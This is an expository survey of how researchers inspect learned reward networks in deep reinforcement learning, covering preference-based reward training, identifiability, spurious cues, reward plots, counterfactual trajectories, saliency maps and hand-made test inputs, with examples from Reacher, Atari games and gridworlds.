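# Interpreting learned reward networks in deep reinforcement learning

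## What is a learned reward network, and why inspect one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number, such as the score in a video game. Most tasks outside games come without a score, and writing a good one by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can try using a simple function of the robot's sensor readings as the reward, but the robot will often score well without doing what the designer wanted.

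One way around the difficulty is to train a neural network on human demonstrations, human judgements or labelled examples to produce the reward. This reward network, or learned reward, takes in a description of one step of the agent's experience and outputs a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total of those numbers large. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues point out in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) that such a network is both a model of what people prefer and a cause of what the agent ends up doing. This makes it attractive to study, though it is hard to interpret.

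### The basic terms, with a robot arm

In Reacher, a simulated task simple enough to illustrate the basic terms, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target point. The *state* $s$ is the information available to the agent at one moment. In the version used in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the state consists of the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the joints' angular velocities, the target's coordinates, and the offset between fingertip and target. The *action* $a$ is a pair of torques, one for each joint. The simulator applies the torques and the arm moves, which produces a new state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a *transition*, and a sequence of consecutive transitions is a *trajectory*.

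A *reward function* gives each transition a number. Reacher comes with a hand-written one:

$$R = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert_2 - \lVert a \rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises effort, so the reward is never above 0. If the fingertip is 0.10 away from the target and the torques are 0.2 and 0.1, the reward is −0.10 − (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.15.

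Even here, the designer has choices. Farama, which maintains a current version of the simulator, gives the effort term a default weight of 0.1, so the same transition earns −0.105. Its version history also lists a bug fix that made the distance term depend on the state after the arm moves instead of the state before. For FetchReach, a similar task with a different arm, Farama offers one reward equal to the negative distance to the target and another that depends only on whether the gripper is within 5 centimetres of it.

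The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 on three successive steps give −0.3 − 0.18 − 0.081 = −0.561. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

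The *ground-truth reward* is the reward the designer intends. In Reacher, it is the formula above. Researchers like such tasks because they can train a reward network without showing the learning algorithm the formula, then use the formula to measure how well the agent did.

### Training a reward network

The most direct way to learn a reward is regression, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the correct rewards for a set of labelled transitions. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained their networks this way, using transitions from an expert policy and labels from the game or gridworld itself. Regression requires a ground-truth reward to copy, so it is little use when a designer needs a learned one. It is still useful as a best case for experiments, because exact labels should produce a more faithful reward than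 noisy human judgements would, and any remaining faults are hard to blame on careless labelling.

People find it easier to compare two performances than to put a number on either, and much of the work on learned rewards starts from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A contractor could also call the pair equal or decline to compare it. To get from these answers to a reward, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be the sums of the network's rewards over clips A and B, here without discounting. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

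$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G_A}}{e^{G_A} + e^{G_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

Suppose the network's rewards sum to −2 over a clip in which the arm moves toward the target, and to −3 over a clip in which it moves away. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

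Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. If the person chose the clip in which the arm closes in, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose the other clip, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the weights more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95.

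In their system, the policy and the reward network trained at the same time. The policy kept producing new clips, people compared some of them, and the network kept updating. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Tien and colleagues instead assembled all their comparisons first, up to 52,326 of them, with answers computed from the ground-truth reward. They then fitted the network to these comparisons and trained a policy on the learned reward. The formula and the loss have hardly changed since 2017; *PrefMoE* (2026) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) both start from them.

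When the available data is expert behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out ways to do this. In a small problem with known dynamics, the reward function must satisfy a set of inequalities, which require the expert's action in every state to lead to at least as high an expected return as any other action. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, so Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb that favours the ones that separate the expert's policy most sharply from worse policies.

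Inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks is often adversarial, as in Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of the agent's current policy, and the reward for a transition is the classifier's log-odds that it came from the expert. The policy trains on that reward and comes to resemble the expert more closely, then the classifier trains on the new behaviour, and the two steps repeat.

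### Why the result is opaque

Even a small reward network can't be understood by reading its weights. The one Tien and colleagues trained has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. With Reacher's thirteen inputs, it has about ten thousand weights, none of them labeled.

Training data alone can't show what a reward network has learned, which is a reason to inspect its weights. Many different functions fit the same data, so a network can match what people preferred without capturing why they preferred it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data, and works out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves.

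Many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to it in every state, does not change which behaviour is best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units, like dollars and cents. The third reason is more troublesome, because the expert's behaviour may not distinguish between rewards that really differ. If Reacher's target were in the same place in every demonstration, a reward for being near the target and a reward for being near that place would fit equally well.

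Moving the target would separate those two, and a similar result holds more generally. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that for a class of policies that choose with some randomness, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. This still assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the theory requires, which people rarely do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate derive how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

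In theory, comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if people's answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and one could ask about every possible pair of trajectory fragments as often as one liked, the answers would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The noise in the answers helps, because how often people choose A over B indicates how much better A is, whereas a perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order.

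Real data falls well short of this. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so a constant added to every reward cancels out of the formula. If people compare only whole trajectories from a common starting state, potential shaping, an adjustment that changes a reward's values without changing which policies are best, also leaves their answers unchanged. More seriously, a finite set of clips covers only some of the states the arm can reach. The network still outputs a reward in the other states, but no comparison has constrained it.

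Skalse and colleagues note that if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy, it makes no difference which one training finds. But that assumes a fixed environment. When the dynamics change, as they do when a robot moves from a simulator to a real workshop, a learned reward that depends on the next state can be almost arbitrary where the two environments differ.

### Spurious cues

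A reward network can also fit its data by relying on a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with reward in the training data but isn't what makes an outcome good. The stock example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a pair of networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver's actions. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the training data, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives the unmasked image has learned to brake when the light is on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the correlation between the light and braking to a hidden common cause, the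 hazard on the road.

The driving network is a policy, but Michaud and colleagues adapt the example to rewards. In their version, a learner sees that the indicator comes on whenever a human driver brakes, and so assigns positive reward to braking while the indicator is on. The driver was braking for some other reason, so a policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

Neither version is an experiment, but de Haan and colleagues cite measurements by Wang and co-workers that show the same pattern in driving policies. In a simulator based on the video game GTA V, a network that also received the car's past positions did better on held-out demonstrations than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove worse, with a distance score of 145 against 269 and an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

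Held-out data fails to expose a spurious cue because the cue and the real cause still occur together there. They stop occurring together when the states change. Training a policy on a reward network causes such a change, because it pushes the policy towards whatever states score highest, including states that no person ever compared.

A learned reward usually can't be checked against the ground-truth reward, since a designer who could write that down would have little need to learn one. High accuracy on held-out data is only weak evidence that the learned reward is right. Tien and colleagues trained a Reacher reward that ordered 96.6 percent of test pairs correctly, but the policy optimised for it spun the arm instead of reaching for the target. It is better to find such a fault before deploying a policy, and preferably before training one. The reward may also be easier to understand than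 the policy.

Researchers can plot a reward network's output over states or along recorded trajectories. A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect the output most. To test a guess about what the network responds to, researchers can use counterfactual inputs, altered by hand or by search. They can also remove potential shaping from a reward, or simplify it in other ways, before showing it to people. Bewley and colleagues replace the network with a reward tree, a decision tree in which each leaf covers a region of states and actions and holds a single reward value.

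## How can a learned reward be displayed over states and trajectories?

When a task has few enough transitions, a researcher can draw the reward for every one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this for gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Each square of their 10-by-10 board contains a circle and four triangles. The circle's colour shows the reward for staying on the square, and each triangle's colour shows the reward for leaving in one of the four directions. The entire reward function fits in one picture with at most 500 coloured patches.

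Patterns among the patches show what the reward depends on. If the reward depends only on the agent's current square, all five patches in each square match. If it depends only on the square the agent ends up on, a triangle pointing right matches the circle in the square to its right.

The simplest reward that Jenner and Gleave draw is 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else, which is easy to read. Adding potential shaping based on the distance to the goal makes the picture much harder to understand, although the best policy stays the same. They also draw rewards learned from data, each stored as a table with one entry per transition because the board is so small. The ones trained on preference comparisons look very noisy, and the ones from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning are even further from the ground truth. Both remain hard to read after Jenner and Gleave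 remove what shaping they can, even though the pictures show the whole reward.

### Traces and slices in continuous control

In mountain car, a standard control task, the agent has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, which vary continuously, so there are infinitely many transitions and a plot can't show them all. Jenner and Gleave instead plot the reward at each time step of an expert's rollout, with five episodes side by side. The reader can see when the reward rises or falls and look up what the car was doing then. Michaud and colleagues plot similar traces for Atari games, where the ground-truth reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. An accurate network therefore produces a flat line with a spike at every point scored, and their Breakout network produced this pattern.

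Many things change at once in a trace, so if the reward climbs while the car gains both height and speed, the trace can't show which of the two raised it. To separate them, the researcher can plot a slice, which varies one or two state variables over a range, holds the others fixed, and shows the network's output as a curve or a heatmap. For mountain car, one heatmap of position against velocity covers every state for a given action. The Reacher network from the previous section has thirteen inputs, and trying every combination of ten values per input would take ten trillion evaluations, so a slice shows only a small part of the function.

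Suppose the slice varies the two coordinates of the offset between fingertip and target, with the torques at zero. The ground-truth reward is then a cone with its peak of 0 at the target, and an offset of 0.03 in one direction and 0.04 in the other gives −0.05. A learned reward that peaks somewhere else, or hardly changes, is suspect. But in Reacher, the joint angles and the target's position determine the offset, so changing the offset alone produces physically impossible states that the network never trained on. Varying the two joint angles and recomputing everything that depends on them is safer. Even then, the slice might look different at another joint speed.

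### The frames with the highest and lowest reward

Slices don't help with images, because changing one pixel means nothing to a viewer. One alternative is to search recorded play for the frames that the network scores highest and lowest. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this for T-REX, their method for learning a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains the network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher return, in the hope that a policy trained on the learned reward will beat the best demonstration, even if all of them are poor. The researchers gave it 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games.

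Many of the extreme frames made sense. In Beam Rider, the highest-scoring frames showed the player destroying an enemy ship, and the lowest showed an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. In Enduro, a racing game, the car was overtaking others in the highest-scoring frames and falling behind in the lowest. The highest-scoring frames for Space Invaders showed every alien gone and the protective barriers intact, which had not happened in any demonstration. Brown and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the highest-scoring frames for Hero, a maze game, and the lowest-scoring frames for Q\*bert, in which the player hops between tiles.

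Brown and colleagues take the displays as a sign that the networks learned relevant features. This is weak evidence, since many different rewards would pick out the same frames. In Breakout, the frames with the highest predicted reward showed a wall with many bricks missing, and those with the lowest showed an untouched wall. A network that rewards breaking bricks would pick out these frames, and so would one that measures how far the game has gone. The training procedure encourages the latter because, in each pair of clips compared, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier in the game than the other. Hero gives a clearer reason for caution. Its lowest-reward frames showed a bomb killing the player's character, which looks right, but the policy trained on that reward scored no points.

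### Predicted return against true return

When the true reward is known, as it is in experiments, a scatter plot can show how well the network's predictions match it over whole trajectories. Each point is one trajectory, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return on the vertical. Brown and colleagues included trajectories far better than any demonstration, because a policy trained with T-REX can reliably outperform the demonstrations only if the network scores such trajectories correctly.

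The predictions tracked the true return well in five games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The policy beat the best demonstration in all five, scoring 221 points to 32 in Breakout. The correlation was weaker in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert, and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Brown and colleagues found that the Pong reward favoured long games that neither side won or lost by much. The Ant policy travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration in the harder test.

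Q\*bert is an exception and shows that a bad plot doesn't always mean a bad policy. Its plot was poor, but its policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. Brown and colleagues watched the policy play and found that it had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily off the edge, which none of the demonstrations contained.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, plotted the same comparison over stretches of play, summing true and predicted reward over 25 steps (less than two seconds) and over 1,000 steps (just over a minute). If the predicted reward matches the game's up to scale and a constant, the points fall on a straight line. They made these plots for networks trained on human comparisons and for networks trained on synthetic comparisons, which a program answered using the game score.

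In Enduro, the learned reward matched the game's score well with both human and synthetic labels. In Q\*bert, the network trained on human labels missed fine differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but this hardly mattered over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few rewards, the match was good with synthetic labels but not with human ones. The human annotator had marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the resulting policy was passive. Labeling mistakes were also unusually harmful in this game. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

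Points off the line show that the learned reward differs from the score, but finding out why takes further work. The network may have fitted its data badly, or it may have learned the preferences of an annotator who wanted something other than a high score.

### What the sample leaves out

Outside small gridworlds, all of these displays show only transitions that someone chose. Expert rollouts are convenient but a poor choice, since an expert rarely enters the states in which a new policy might go wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on expert rollouts in a gridworld whose goal was in one of two corners. Its output closely matched the true reward on those rollouts, so a trace would have shown no obvious problem. When they put goals in both corners, the network output about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, instead of the correct 1 and 0. The error was harmless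 because reaching a goal still received the highest reward.

Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true reward using play from one fixed policy, and with synthetic labels the two matched well. They then froze reward networks from their most successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new policies earned more and more predicted reward while their game scores collapsed. A looser match over 25 steps in the plots was a hint of this problem, and Ibarz and colleagues connect it with policies that exploit badly timed rewards. But the plots covered only the old policy's play, so they couldn't show how a new policy would exploit this weakness.

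One partial remedy is to draw the sample from many sources, including random play, half-trained policies and policies trained on the learned reward. Another is to start from recorded states and look at what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Counterfactual trajectories

An established way to explain an agent's behaviour is to compare what it did with what it might have done. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several methods that compare the two by the reward each earns. Researchers usually trust the reward and use it to judge which behaviour is better. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a patient's insulin doses over an hour earn a return of 12.8 and a slightly different series of doses earns 13.7, which suggests that the second treatment is better. In *Explaining Learned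 Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) instead use the comparison to explain the reward function. The reader sees both behaviours and uses the difference in reward to work out what the reward network responds to.

Their explanation is a pair of partial trajectories, an original $t_{org}$ and a counterfactual $t_{cf}$, that begin in the same state and then follow different actions. Each comes with the average reward that the learned reward $R_\theta$ gives its states:

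$$\bar r(t) = \frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{s \in t} R_\theta(s)$$

In one illustration, a car drives straight and receives a reward of 4, and in the counterfactual trajectory it swerves towards the other lane and receives 2. A reader might guess that the network penalises either swerving or being near the other lane. One pair of trajectories can't distinguish these explanations, so the reader needs several pairs.

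A counterfactual made by taking actions in the environment is always one that the environment can produce. Altering single states would be simpler, but it could produce states that no sequence of actions can reach, and it would miss behaviour that unfolds over several steps.

Almost any deviation yields a pair, but most pairs are uninformative, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria adapted from research on explanations in psychology and machine learning.

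| Criterion | What it favours | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | Absolute difference between the two average rewards | 0.982 |
| Proximity | Similar trajectories | Distance between the two, kept small | 0.980 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Difference from earlier pairs in length, starting time and whether the counterfactual earns more or less | 0.576 |
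| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters | How strongly the policy favours some actions there | 0.528 |
| Realisticness | Counterfactuals that a policy trained on this reward might produce | Counterfactual's average reward minus the original's | 0.303 |
| Sparsity | Short pairs | Combined length, kept small | 0.851 |

The proximity measure matches each step of one trajectory with the closest step of the other and averages the distances, then repeats this in the opposite direction and keeps the larger average. The paper describes state importance as the negative entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is high when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. But the printed formula, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, is the entropy itself, which is high when the probability is spread evenly across actions.

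The criteria can conflict. The swerving car has a validity of 2 but a realisticness of −2, because it earns less than the original. A counterfactual that earned 6 would have the same validity and a realisticness of +2. Wehner and colleagues rescale each criterion to lie between 0 and 1, then take a weighted sum to get a single quality value.

They find high-quality pairs in two ways. The more thorough one adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree in which each node is a partial trajectory and each branch is an action, including an action that ends the trajectory. From a given starting state, the search

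1. selects a node that still has untried actions, balancing promising branches against rarely visited ones;
2. adds the result of one of those actions to the tree;
3. plays on with random actions until the trajectory ends, and computes the quality value of the resulting pair;
4. uses that value to update its estimates for the earlier nodes.

After ten rounds, the method selects the best action, then repeats the process from the next state until the trajectory ends. It does this starting from each state of the original trajectory and keeps the best pair. To save time, it ignores actions that the policy would almost never take.

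The second method, deviate and continue, needs less computation. At each state of the original trajectory, it samples actions from the policy until one leads somewhere the original did not go. It makes three such deviations and then follows the policy, with a 55 percent chance of stopping at each step. It again selects the pair with the highest quality value. Both methods have to return the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

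### Testing the explanations on a neural network

Wehner and colleagues tested the methods in Emergency, a gridworld that represents a burning building. The player has 75 steps to rescue seven people and fight the fire, with obstacles in the way. The ground-truth reward is 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step spent using the fire extinguisher. They trained a policy on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its rollouts as expert demonstrations, and used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from them. They then produced one pair for each of 1,000 rollouts of the policy learned alongside this reward. As a baseline, they made pairs with a random starting point and random actions.

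| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

Monte Carlo search found the best pairs by this measure but took about four hours to find a thousand. Both search methods tended to select pairs from the early part of an episode, where the learned reward fluctuated more.

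A high quality value doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from the pair. To test whether the pairs were informative, Wehner and colleagues used a four-layer neural network in place of a human reader. They described each trajectory by 46 hand-made features, such as the number of people saved, the distance to the extinguisher and the number of steps spent next to a wall. They trained the network on 800 pairs from one method to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference between the two averages. They then measured how well its predictions correlated with the learned reward on 600 new pairs drawn from all three methods.

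Networks trained on pairs from Monte Carlo search did best. Those trained on pairs from deviate and continue were significantly worse, and those trained on random pairs were much worse. No correlation was above 0.60, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 36 percent of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and information lost in the 46 features. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

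Wehner and colleagues also varied the weights to see which criteria mattered. Across 30 random sets of weights, the weight on validity had the strongest positive correlation with prediction quality. Giving sparsity more weight made little difference or slightly worsened predictions, yet the best of the 30 sets, shown in the table of criteria, gives it a weight of 0.851. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to chance.

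The result shows that the pairs contain information about the reward that carries over to new trajectories, including ones generated in a different way. It's unclear whether the contrast itself helps, because there was no comparison with a network trained on the same number of single trajectories and their rewards. The pairs also stay close to one policy's behavior, departing from it for about three steps with Monte Carlo search, so the sampling problem remains. All the results come from one learned reward in one small environment.

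It is unclear how much of this carries over to people. No one will study 800 pairs, and a person can keep only a few features in mind, whereas the network used 46 that the researchers had chosen for it. Short pairs may matter far more to people than they did to the network. The weights were also the ones that had worked best for a network of this kind.

When Wehner and colleagues used linear regression instead of a network as the stand-in for a human inspector, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and deviate and continue outperformed Monte Carlo search. They treat this as weak evidence because the linear model did badly overall, but it suggests that the best explanation depends on who learns from it. The stand-in's task was also easier in one respect than a human inspector's, because it had to predict the learned reward, whereas a person has to notice that the reward is wrong, which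 requires comparing it with what they want.

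## How do saliency maps and hand-made inputs show what a reward network responds to?

Plotting a learned reward shows how much reward the network gives, but not which part of the input is responsible. Researchers can find out by changing part of the input and checking whether the reward changes. A saliency map does this for every part of an input, while a hand-made input changes one thing the researcher has chosen, to test a specific guess.

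### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented it for image classifiers, and Michaud and colleagues applied it to reward networks. The researcher picks a transition and runs the network to get its reward. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how each weight affects the training loss, then computes how each input affects the reward:

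$$g_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are all the numbers that describe $s$, $a$ and $s'$. The map shows the size of each $g_i$, usually as brightness.

The gradients of Reacher's ground-truth reward can be calculated by hand. If the fingertip is 0.03 from the target in one direction and 0.04 in the other, and the torques are 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients are −0.6 and −0.8 for the two offsets and −0.4 and −0.2 for the torques. They are 0 for the joint speeds, which the formula doesn't use, so large joint-speed gradients in a learned Reacher reward would be a reason to look further. Tien and colleagues include such gradient maps for their control rewards.

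Gradient sizes can mislead because they depend on the input's units. Changing the offset's units from metres to centimetres would divide its gradients by 100 without changing the reward. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes in the input. If a network outputs 1 within 5 centimetres of a target and 0 everywhere else, the gradient 20 centimetres away is zero, even though the output depends only on distance.

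### Occlusion maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that, with images, the gradient can also correspond to a change with no physical meaning, such as a faint pattern of pixels that no game would display. They instead blur one small region of the image at a time and record how much the output changes.

Let $I$ be the image and $A(I)$ a copy blurred all over, with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 3 pixels. A mask $M_{ij}$ is highest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, following a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered image mixes the two versions:

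$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so the result is blurred around $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues designed the method for policies and for value networks, which estimate future return. Since a value network outputs a single number, as a reward network does, its saliency formula carries over directly:

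$$S_R(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(I) - R(\Phi(I,i,j))\big)^2$$

If blurring a region lowers the reward from 0.9 to 0.3, that region's saliency is 0.18. An increase of the same size would also give 0.18, so the map doesn't show whether blurring raised or lowered the reward.

Computing this for every pixel of an 80-by-80 frame would take 6,400 runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues compute it only for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and then enlarge the map to the size of the frame.

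They chose blurring because covering a region with a grey square adds new edges and colours, which can themselves change the output. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain. When the input is a stack of successive frames, as in the Atari networks that Michaud and colleagues trained, blurring can also remove information about movement.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents they knew were relying on the wrong cue. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most probable action, then trained agents to predict what the expert would do. Control agents got random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes an evaluation in which one perturbation method's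 maps depended little on what the network had learned.

### Choosing a map

Michaud and colleagues recommend the raw gradient when the inputs are largely independent, as in a gridworld where each square is one pixel. Occlusion suits large images in which the relevant features are contiguous blocks of pixels, as in most Atari games. The blur should be about as large as those features, because changing a single pixel may not affect the reward.

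They also tried four other methods:

- integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one;
- Guided Grad-CAM, which combines pixel gradients with a coarser map from the network's later layers;
- DeepLift, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input;
- Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

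Michaud and colleagues report that all four performed poorly in their setting but don't elaborate, so this is more of a practical tip than a finding about the methods in general. *SIR* (2026) reports a similar problem with Grad-CAM, which it used on a robot's policy for closing a drawer. Over a whole rollout, the highlighted areas covered nearly the entire image, which made the maps useless for interpreting the policy.

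Recent saliency research in reinforcement learning often explains policies, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A policy's saliency map can't replace one for the reward network, because an agent may need information to reach a goal even when that information is irrelevant to whether reaching the goal is good.

### Attention over time steps

People who compare two clips may base their choice on one or two moments, such as a fall. The standard Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards in each clip with equal weight. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted sum instead, and the weights indicate which moments mattered.

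Their network is a transformer, an architecture that combines information across the steps of a sequence using learned attention weights. For a clip of $H$ steps, it outputs a reward $\hat r_t$ at each step, based on everything up to that step. It also computes how much attention $\alpha_{i,t}$ each step $i$ places on each step $t$. These are positive and sum to 1 for each $i$. The importance of step $t$ is the average attention it receives, and the clip's score is the weighted sum of its rewards:

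$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,t}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

If the first step of a two-step clip places attention of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two steps, and the second step places 0.5 on each, the importance weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Training is otherwise the same as with the standard model.

Kim and colleagues plot the rewards and importance weights for two clips from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the successful clip, the importance weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal. In the failed clip, it spikes when the robot flips over. The reward instead rises as the robot approaches the goal and stays low when the robot gets stuck and flips.

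These are only illustrations, and the spikes are easy to overinterpret. Kim and colleagues train the policy using only $\hat r_t$ and discard the importance weights. So the weights help explain how the network predicts a person's choice between clips, but they don't show which moments earn the policy reward. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) does use attention to shape the reward, by training a transformer to predict an episode's return and using its attention to assign credit to each step.

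### From a map to a hypothesis in CoinFlipGoal

A saliency map shows which parts of an input a network is sensitive to, but not what the network computes from them. Michaud and colleagues show how to learn more about that computation in CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld in which each observation is an 11-by-11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, the environment randomly places a goal block in the top left or bottom right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching and covering the goal, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an expert's rollouts to predict this reward from the images $s$ and $s'$.

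The environment's code looks up where the goal is in $s$, then checks whether the agent covers that position in $s'$. It needs both images because the agent hides the goal by covering it. But gradient maps for six transitions showed far larger gradients for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. The network had apparently learned a different rule that hardly used $s$.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 if not. This rule is always right on the training data, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it. But other rules would also rely on $s'$ alone. For example, the network might output 1 whenever the agent is in one of the two corners. That rule would fit an expert's rollouts well too, since an expert has no reason to visit the empty corner.

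To test their guess, they made three transitions by hand and ran the network on them.

| Altered transition | Correct reward | Prediction of the guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The second also rules out the corner rule, which would have given 1. The third result doesn't quite fit, and Michaud and colleagues conclude that the network penalises visible goals instead of rewarding their absence.

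Saliency maps and hand-made inputs work well together. A map is quick to make and covers every input, so it helps a researcher form a hypothesis. Inputs altered by hand take longer to make, but they can show that the hypothesis is wrong. Wehner and colleagues automate part of this work by searching for informative counterfactuals, though the reader still has to come up with the hypothesis.

### Whether the wrong rule matters

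In TwoGoals, the version with goals in both corners, the same network's outputs were too low, although reaching a goal still scored highest. The network also doesn't simply subtract the number of visible goals from 1. That rule would fit all three hand-made tests, but in TwoGoals it would give −1 whenever the agent is away from both goals, and the network's output there was only slightly negative.

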